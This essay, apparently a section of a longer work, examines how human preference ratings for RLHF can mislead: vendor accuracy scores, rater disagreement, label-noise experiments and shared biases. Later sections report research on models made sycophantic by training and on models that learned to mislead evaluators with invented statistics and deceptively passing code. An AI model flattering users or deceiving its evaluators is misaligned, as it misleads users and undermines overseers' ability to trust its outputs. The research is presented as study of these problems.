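The vendors' reasons for secrecy are more mixed. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the platform doesn't explain suspensions to keep scammers from learning its methods. She objected that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people". A vendor can reasonably hide how it detects AI use from raters who might be using AI, but it could still tell a suspended rater which tasks were the problem and have a different reviewer recheck them.

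## What an accuracy score leaves out

An accuracy score of 97% is hard to interpret because many comparisons have no clear correct answer. This would be true even if a vendor's raters had all the time they needed, never asked a chatbot, and couldn't recognise gold tasks.

### Agreement in two early projects

The best-known agreement rates come from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which reported that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, gave them a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters who came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers themselves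 agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

Anthropic reported a lower figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its raters agreed with its own researchers about 63% of the time, which it called poor. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Anthropic had picked its raters for the quality of their writing and conversation, expecting good writers to be good judges too. It hoped that varied data from a crowd would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

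These rates are far below the 95% to 99% accuracy that GlobalLogic and the clients of the Chinese annotation centres demanded. InstructGPT's raters would have averaged about 73% if GlobalLogic had scored them against one another, and both they and the OpenAI researchers would have failed.

### How both figures can be right

A high accuracy score and a much lower agreement rate can both be correct, because vendors choose gold tasks that have definite answers, while ordinary comparisons often don't have one. Suppose half the pairs are clear and the other half are matters of taste. Each rater picks the better answer on 97% of the clear pairs, and raters split evenly on the rest. Two raters will then agree on 94% of the clear pairs and 50% of the others, or 72% overall, which is almost exactly the InstructGPT figure. If the vendor takes all its gold tasks from the clear half, the same raters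 will have an average accuracy score of 97%.

Real data isn't divided so sharply. But careful, honest raters would also agree about 63% of the time, the rate Anthropic reported, if they split 75 to 25 on every pair.

In the invented batch, half the choices depend on taste, and a rater could reverse all of them without changing the accuracy score. A developer who reads 97% as "three wrong choices in every hundred" has misunderstood that half, where no choice is wrong.

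### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three reasons a developer might ask for ratings. The reason determines what a rater can be accurate about, and therefore what the accuracy score means.

Under the extension model, a good rater chooses what the designers would have chosen, and the designers can overrule any rater they disagree with. A score against the designers' own gold answers therefore measures what they want to know.

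Under the evidence model, raters tell the designers something they don't already know. If it is a fact, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine, an accuracy score makes sense as long as whoever wrote the gold answers has established the facts. Knowing how to build a chatbot doesn't qualify the designers to do this. Raters may instead provide evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether it is offensive to repeat certain song lyrics. If their task is to predict other people's opinions, a vendor could score them by comparing their predictions with a poll. But if the raters are a sample of the community, their own opinions are the data, and a rater who honestly reports an unusual opinion hasn't made a mistake.

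Under the authority model, raters decide the question, much as a small legislature would. Their choices count because of who the raters are, whether or not those choices match an independent standard. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative group of raters and a developer that agrees to respect their decisions. Dropping raters for a low accuracy score would then be like expelling legislators for voting with the minority.

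| Role of the raters | Example | What a score against gold answers measures | What high agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | How well the rater predicts the designers' choices | Raters understand the designers' wishes in the same way |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose correct? | How often the rater gets facts right, if the gold answers are right | Raters are right, or share a mistake |
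| Evidence about opinion | Is it offensive to repeat these lyrics? | How close the rater is to the opinion of whoever wrote the gold answers | The community is united, or the sample is too narrow |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? | Conformity | The vote was one-sided |

Most commercial rating seems closest to extension, because the developer writes the instructions and the vendor removes raters who don't follow them. GlobalLogic's and Mercor's raters are not a random sample of the public, so authority is more an ideal than a description of their work.

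Developers don't usually tell raters which role they have. Coyne points out that OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards. One rater might apply what they took to be company policy, while another followed their own conscience. They could disagree without either misjudging the answer, and Coyne suggests this partly explains the low agreement rates in published projects.

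Coyne proposes collecting separate judgements on matters such as style, facts and offensiveness, and treating each according to the role that suits it. This would also make accuracy scores much easier to interpret. But most preference data records only one overall choice. A rater who picks the warm answer may be judging its tone, the soundness of its advice or its attitude to the user, and a single score covers all of these.

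### Why careful raters choose differently

When two raters choose different answers, one may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. To find out which was more common, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual ratings in MultiPref, which has four judgements per pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored both answers separately. It counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

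They then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the cases from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, one answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Formatting mattered in 20% and 32% of cases. In about a fifth of cases in each dataset, the request was ambiguous. When one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described itself as a database, and the other showed a command prompt, as a real server would. Errors in the answers, which raters may have missed or weighed differently, were a factor in only 14% and 24% of cases.

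Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. This is probably true of a large share of the pairs, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so finding a difference in length doesn't prove that raters chose on that basis. A little carelessness can also produce a lot of disagreement. If each of a pair's four raters slipped at random on one pair in ten, at least one would dissent on 34% of pairs. Better evidence for differences in taste is that some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's.

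Sorting disagreements by cause also requires judgement. Three of the researchers independently sorted the same pairs, and their kappa was just under 0.6, well below the 0.75 that Claru asked of raters in its advertisement.

Differences in taste can also change who does the rating. If a vendor's reviewers tend to like long answers, raters who prefer short ones will score lower on accuracy, and the vendor will gradually lose them. Agreement will then rise, and the vendor may take that as a sign of improving quality.

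### Ratings without a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt an assumption behind all this, that a rater who chooses an answer prefers it. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Converse in which people who were asked the same political questions at different times often gave very different answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

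Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), its 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial subjects, and scored 68,371 responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response from the same model to the same message more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted these cases into four kinds.

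| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the form requires an answer | One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's own words scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
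| Genuine preference | A real view, here one that hadn't fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

They think developers should treat each kind of response differently. Non-attitudes contain no information about values, so developers should leave them out or give them little weight. Constructed preferences contain some information, but a differently worded question might have produced the opposite answer. To deal with artefacts, developers should improve the form or the screening. Only genuine preferences are fully suitable for training.

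The 44 cases can't show how common each kind is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent, which excluded stable preferences. PRISM's participants also scored several responses to the same message together, so a greeting could reasonably get a lower score when it appeared beside a better one. Even so, it is hard to see what opinion about a greeting would explain scores ranging from 10 to 100.

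A broader count in the same paper is less reliable. Of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM scored by the same person, 136 (about 20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those pairs involved identical responses, and a person can consistently give different scores to different responses.

### Harm ratings and the 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, yet people's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. For the pair asking how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average rating was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other, and one person rated them 100 and 0. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse,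 but 7.9% of the time people rated it at least 16 points less harmful than the other. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, so some of these cases are debatable.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of verdicts and shifts the average rating by 13.2 points. Both figures are larger than their appendix supports. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

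To test the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure probably comes from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. But only the 17 changes from the more consistent half show the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

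Eleven per cent is still a large effect for a change of raters. It would probably be smaller in ordinary data, because Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, where a small shift can change the outcome.

Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency also has a problem. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who distinguishes a worried question about self-harm from a request for instructions will look less consistent than one who rates everything about self-harm at 90, although the first is arguably the better rater. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings.

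Li, Mire and colleagues instead attribute the disagreement in the same data to people's values and experience. People who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But these and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation on their own, so unstable opinions could also explain much of it.

An accuracy score can't show whether a rater had no preference or understood the question differently. A rater with no preference between two answers still has to choose one, and will match the reference answer about half the time. Scoring raters on whether they repeat their own choices, as Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed, would catch the undecided rater but miss differences in interpretation. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can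 be perfectly consistent while judging different things. Vendors also can't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and personality barely predicted inconsistency.

### Confident answers with mistakes in them

Raters make the same mistakes on some questions that do have a right answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, recruited raters through Prolific and accepted only native English speakers whose previous work had a 100% approval rating. One group marked specific errors in 900 outputs, most of them from language models, and another group gave the same outputs an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, much more than factual errors did.

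The researchers also planted attention checks, in which one of the two answers responded to a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. A vendor that used these checks as gold tasks would have judged its raters highly accurate.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as cautiously or assertively. Raters marked errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows how many answers each group thought contained a factual error, excluding refusals.

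| Style of answer | According to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters ranked the three styles by number of errors in exactly the reverse of the correct order. They found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, which also tended to get higher marks for overall quality.

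The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the differences in their own column come from just a few answers. They also knew what they were testing, and acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between 4.3% and 20.3% for normal answers is too wide for either problem to explain easily.

Haste may be part of the explanation. Raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid 60 pence per pair and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. The experiment didn't test how well the same people would have done with half an hour. The models are also long out of date and made many mistakes that current ones would avoid. But there is no obvious reason why readers would have lost their tendency to trust a confident tone.

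### Why a majority vote doesn't help

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several people and take the majority's choice. This works very well against random error. If three raters judge a pair independently and each has a 75% chance of being right, the chance that at least two are right is

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

With fifteen raters, the accuracy of the majority vote rises to 98%. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group's majority vote is more reliable.

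The theorem also works in reverse. Suppose one answer is confident and false, the other is cautious and true, and each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the false one. The chance that a majority of three gets it wrong is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.65

| Number of raters | Majority is wrong if each rater is wrong 25% of the time | Majority is wrong if each rater is wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
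| 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 16% | 65% |
| 5 | 10% | 68% |
| 15 | 2% | 79% |

When a confident tone leads most raters to prefer the wrong response in a pair, a developer who pays for fifteen ratings of that pair will be wrong more often than one who pays for a single rating, and will have more confidence in the result. This can happen even if the raters don't copy one another.

A bias like this can also give a less accurate rater the higher accuracy score. Suppose one pair in ten is misleading in this way, the rest are easy, and the vendor scores raters against the majority of fifteen others. A rater who always picks the true answer will match the majority on all the easy pairs but on only 21% of the misleading ones, for an accuracy score of 92%. A rater who gets the easy pairs right but falls for the confident answer in every misleading pair will score 98%. If the vendor required GlobalLogic's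 97%, it would drop the first rater and keep the second.

In 2022, Anthropic found that its raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, even though it had told them that "lying isn't helpful" and they could have checked the links by clicking. Anthropic hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. If most raters don't click, using fifteen raters instead of three will usually not improve the result.

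Coyne treats agreement between raters as a reasonable check when the raters are providing evidence about facts. That seems right if most raters can find the fact in the time they have. If they can't, a high agreement rate may only mean that they all relied on the same impression.

### Comparisons with a clearly better answer

Many comparisons are not like this, which is a fair point in defense of accuracy scores. Raters' preferences did not diverge on 61% of the pairs in MultiPref and 76% of those in HelpSteer2. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the ordinary view of rating works when raters understand the criterion the same way, have settled views and can express them on the form. Disagreement is then mostly random error, and averaging removes it. They think many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, particularly when one answer is obviously better.

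Hosking and colleagues' raters were much better at some judgements than others. Their agreement was 0.94 (1 is perfect) on whether an answer was a refusal, but only 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. A rater can see in a few seconds that a chatbot has declined to answer, listed six artefacts for the museum instead of five, or answered the wrong question. Someone who keeps getting such things wrong is careless or has misunderstood the task, and a vendor is right to want to know.

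A low score on clear cases is more informative than a high one. A rater who fails them will probably do badly on harder pairs too, but a rater who passes may still trust mistakes that are stated confidently, as Hosking and colleagues' raters did. The usefulness of a 97% score depends on how much of the batch resembles the gold tasks, which could be nearly all of it when raters check whether answers follow exact instructions and almost none when they choose between warm and blunt advice.

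## How rating errors reach the reward model and the trained model

An accuracy score counts all wrong choices equally, but they don't have equal effects in training. If a rater's mistakes are random, the reward model scores better and worse answers closer together but still mostly ranks them correctly. If the mistakes all favour confident answers, the reward model will reward confidence, and the language model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

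### What random error does

Suppose careful raters choose the warm answer for the panicking presenter with probability p, and slips reverse a share e of their choices. Someone clicks the wrong button, for example, or stops concentrating near the end of a shift. The share of records in which the warm answer wins is then

observed preference = (1 - e)p + e(1 - p)

The first term covers raters who meant to choose the warm answer and did, and the second covers those who meant to choose the blunt answer but chose the warm one by mistake. If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the observed preference for the warm answer is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. The warm answer still has the higher reward, as it would at any error rate below 50%.

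Guessing has the same effect as slipping. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, a rater who guesses on 40% of pairs and judges the rest carefully also produces an observed preference of 0.68.

A smaller gap takes more data to detect. A developer needs roughly 1/(1 - 2e)² times as many ratings to find out, with the same confidence as before, which answer careful raters prefer.

| Error rate | Records in which the warm answer wins | Reward gap | Ratings needed, compared with no error |
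|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Random error also shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones. With 20% error, no gap can exceed 1.39, even if every careful rater would make the same choice. Suppose 99% of careful raters reject an answer that gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, and 60% prefer the answer with the better layout in another pair. Without error, the gaps are 4.60 and 0.41, so the first is about eleven times the second. With 20% error, they are 1.35 and 0.24, a ratio of less than six. A developer can compensate for weaker rewards by reducing the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, but that doesn't restore the relative difference between a serious fault and a trivial one.

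### Two raters with the same score

Suppose two raters label the same 1,000 pairs, all of which have a correct answer. In 100 of the pairs, a confident false answer appears beside a cautious true one. The first rater makes a mistake on one pair in ten, whatever the pair contains. The second chooses the confident false answer in all 100 of those pairs and makes no other mistakes.

| Rater | Right on 900 ordinary pairs | Right on 100 misleading pairs | Accuracy score |
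|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | About 810 | About 90 | 90% |
| Falls for confidence | 900 | 0 | 90% |

A vendor that checked every pair would give both raters the same score. If its gold tasks came only from the ordinary pairs, the second rater would score 100% and look clearly better.

On the misleading pairs, the first rater's data gives the true answer a reward advantage of ln(90/10), or about 2.2. In the second rater's data the false answer wins every time, so its reward keeps rising for as long as training continues. The damage extends beyond questions like those 100, because a language model can bluff on any question it can't answer reliably, and a reward model trained on the second rater's choices will probably favour a bluff wherever it appears.

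Real workforces contain both kinds of rater. If each kind supplies half the ratings, the true answer wins 45% of the misleading comparisons and its reward falls slightly below the false one's. The true answer gets the higher reward only if the second kind supplies less than 44% of the ratings. Above that share, buying more ratings from the same workforce makes the wrong result more certain, as it does with a majority vote.

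### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of random error by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some records before training. Two teams did this in 2024 and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found that the trained model can be highly sensitive to errors in preference data. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its ratings as correct. They then generated eight answers to each prompt with a 770-million-parameter language model and used the reward model to label the better answer in each pair. They corrupted a chosen share of these labels and trained the smaller model on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the pairs, without a separate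 reward model. They measured success by how often the reward model rated the trained model's answers above the starting model's.

The experiment used replies from an AI assistant and summaries of Reddit posts. Below 30% error, each extra ten percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little at 45% error, but at 50% it made the model worse. We would expect this curve from the amount of data needed at each error rate, which less than doubles when error rises from 10% to 20% but quadruples when it rises from 30% to 40%.

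In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) called preference datasets "extremely noise invariant". They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. Performance generally did not drop much until the researchers had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels.

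The results differ mainly because Shen and colleagues measured only how often the reward model ranked the right answer first. Random error shrinks the gap between two rewards without reversing it, so it barely affects this measure. Shen and colleagues did see the gaps shrink, as their reward models' predicted probabilities clustered closer to 50% when they flipped more labels. Gao and colleagues evaluated the final language model, which depends on the size of the gaps as well as their direction.

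Keeping 78.9% of peak accuracy is also worse than it sounds, because guessing gets half the pairs right. That result came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, on which a good reward model scores about 72%. If the model peaked at 72%, it fell to about 57%, losing more than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

The two sets of results are fairly consistent once we allow for this. Both teams found modest losses at moderate error rates, and Shen and colleagues found that robustness broke down at about the error rate where Gao and colleagues' losses began to accelerate. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowd workers disagreed with experts 19% to 37% of the time, so ordinary preference data may be close to that point.

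Neither experiment tested a shared bias. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error: uniformly random flips, flips that are more likely on close pairs, and random noise added to the rewards. All three did similar harm at the same rate, so the researchers concluded that the harm depends on the rate of error, not the type. This holds for the types they tried, but none of those favours a particular kind of answer. Both raters in the example make errors 10% of the time.

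A later paper, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), comes closer by making the chance of a flip depend on features of the pair, such as length. Accuracy again fell sharply as flips increased, and DPO was among the most sensitive methods. The researchers' method, which estimates the chance that each pair's label is flipped, held up best. But they had created the flips themselves, so they could check that those estimates were right. A developer with real ratings doesn't know which features caused raters' errors.

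### More data or cleaner data

The flipping experiments are also relevant to throughput targets, which are based on the assumption that more ratings are worth having. Gao and colleagues tried discarding every pair on which their large model was less than about 80% confident. This removed over half the data, yet the trained model improved when the errors were of the kinds that cluster on close pairs, though not when labels were flipped uniformly at random. The test makes the method look better than it would in practice, because the confidence scores came from the same model that determined which labels were correct.

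Shen and colleagues found that doubling the data raised a reward model's accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and larger models gained less. On one set of tests, 10,000 examples from a safety dataset worked better than 140,000 from Anthropic's. A rater who hurries to double their output may therefore add very little, particularly if hurrying leads to more errors.

Developers can also try to repair the labels they have. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human choices in a dataset, then reversed the ones it disagreed with. The reversed choices made up 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of a set of summaries. Language models trained on the altered data did better overall, which suggests that more of the reversed labels were wrong than right. But if most raters are misled by confident answers, the reward model will learn to favor them, and this procedure will reverse the choices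 of the few raters who checked the facts.

### Training on raters' scores

The most direct way to test whether accuracy scores predict good data would be to divide a vendor's records by the raters' scores, train the same model on each part, and compare the results. No public study seems to have done this. Vendors have the scores and developers have the training results, so together they could run the experiment with data they already have.

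*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) is the nearest substitute. It estimates each rater's reliability from the preference data itself and gives more reliable raters more weight in training. On a scale where 0.5 is about as good as chance, raters averaged 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2, the two datasets whose disagreements Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined. Most MultiPref raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and a few scored below 0.4. HelpSteer2's smaller group ranged from 0.479 to 0.699.

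This is good evidence that treating all raters alike wastes information. But neither dataset has gold answers for its ordinary pairs, so the estimates presumably depend on how closely each rater agrees with the others. Like the Dawid-Skene method, this can give a low score to a rater who noticed an error that the others missed. Even the lowest scores may contain useful information. A rater who is right 35% of the time does worse than chance, most likely because they misread the scale or wanted something different from the other raters.

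### Preference data that rewards agreement

A preference for answers that agree with the user is a well-studied shared bias in preference data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model fitted to these features correctly predicted raters' choices on 71.3% of new pairs, roughly matching a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

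Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a rater's choice. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, and no single feature changed them by more than about six percentage points. This effect is small in one comparison, but training can enlarge it. If agreement turns an even split between two answers into 56 to 44, it adds 0.24 to the agreeing answer's reward. The trained model then favours that answer by 1.3 to 1 when τ, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 1, and by 11 to 1 when τ is 0.1.

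Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this happens when, among the answers the starting model is likely to write, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than the others. Suppose a model endorses the user's mistaken belief in 30% of its answers, and endorsement earns 0.5 more reward on average. If the answers differ in no other way, training raises the share to 41% with τ at 1 and to 54% with τ at 0.5. The raters don't have to prefer agreement in every pair, or even know that they prefer it. In the paper's computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every setup.

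They also derive the smallest correction that would stop sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty on agreement. In the simple example, the developer would subtract 0.5 from the reward of every answer that endorses the mistake. But someone has to recognise the mistake first, and the raters may have missed it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise and proposes a way to audit preference data for biases that come from raters' state when they judge.

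Sharma and colleagues' feature has an important weakness as evidence of flattery, because a user's beliefs are often correct and a good answer will then match them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the question with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Across three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied. The largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data can create pressure to agree on some questions but doesn't reward flattery uniformly. This seems the better description, though even limited pressure is enough to cause trouble on the questions it affects.

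### When the user is wrong

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where agreeing with the user was clearly wrong. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices, scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

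Human raters had the same difficulty. The researchers asked five people about each pair and didn't let them look anything up. The raters mostly preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users who held the mistaken belief, so they had no pride at stake, and when they chose the false explanation they seem simply to have found it convincing. These false explanations were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. Ordinary sycophantic answers would presumably have fooled fewer people.

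This reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeated mistakes and feedback slanted towards what the user wanted to hear both became more common. Some sycophancy was present before that stage began, so raters' preferences can't have been the only cause. The models are long obsolete, but Shapira and colleagues' analysis doesn't depend on them.

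### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could still judge a model's answers after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

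The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using one reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on the general preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated one. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

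People then judged answers from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
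| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

People's approval of the answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, people ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before RLHF, a model might argue for one option and finish by supporting the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and people found its invented evidence more believable. In one case it backed a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only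 26.8% of the full set. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator could easily see its mistake.

An accuracy check did not prevent any of this. The researchers hired 45 people for the question task, had each judge ten practice arguments, and kept 35 after removing those with very low accuracy. They also paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Carelessness doesn't explain the result either, because people used the full three minutes for both models' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's.

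The best evidence that the reward caused the problem is a comparison run in which Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong answers increased far less.

Wen and colleagues set a time limit for the people who tested the models, but not for the people whose judgements the first reward model was based on. Their result therefore doesn't prove that rushed raters produce misleading models. It shows that unhurried ratings can also train a model to mislead, at least when the people it has to convince are in a hurry. The study didn't vary the time limit for either group, and the researchers suggest repeating the test with more and less capable people.

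Three minutes was too short to read a whole passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about a quarter of an hour to read. Evaluators could check only a small part of each passage against the argument, much like a rater with a five-minute AET and two long answers. The language models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. A current model would get far more of these questions right, but it could presumably also defend its wrong answers more convincingly.

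### Does a more accurate reward model help?

Developers test a reward model much as vendors test a rater, by counting how often it picks the better answer. Suppose the same raters label both the training data and the test pairs. A reward model trained on the rater who is always misled by confidence could then predict that rater's choices almost perfectly. A model trained on the rater who errs at random could predict at most about 90% of that rater's choices, because nothing in a pair indicates when the rater will err. The reward model that favours bluffing would therefore get the higher accuracy score.

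Even with correct labels, a reward model's accuracy is an incomplete guide to how well the trained model will perform. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that language models generally did best with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to answer factual questions, using separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. For each reward, they tried reward models from different stages of training, which for factuality ranged from 64% to 77% accurate.

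"Paradox" is too strong a word for what Chen and colleagues found. They used one dataset and small models, and they graded the results with three other reward models that were only about 70% to 78% accurate themselves. With graders that inaccurate, a better language model could easily have scored lower. For relevance, they found that the most useful reward model gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one, and they suggest this may have led the language model to try a wider range of answers.

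### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this idea about variety into a theorem. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also needs the rewards to differ enough to show how the language model should change. Reward variance measures this difference as the average squared distance of each answer's reward from the mean, over the answers the language model is likely to write.

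Suppose the model is equally likely to write the warm answer and the blunt one. A reward model that scores them 1.5 and 0.4 produces a reward variance of 0.30, while one that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 produces a variance of 0.000025. Both rank the pair correctly, but the second provides almost no training signal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power -1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

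They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained it with an artificial reward that ranked every answer correctly but shrank the differences between the answers' scores. This raised the true reward much more slowly than training with ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. In the first couple of rounds, training with an imperfect reward model worked better than training with the true reward itself.

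The imperfect reward models lost their advantage with longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the language model learned to produce answers that scored well but weren't good. A combination of variance and accuracy best predicted early progress, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for variance alone. Accuracy on the model's own answers had a slightly negative correlation, partly because the comparison included the artificial reward. Razin and colleagues still consider accuracy desirable because it makes a reward model harder to exploit.

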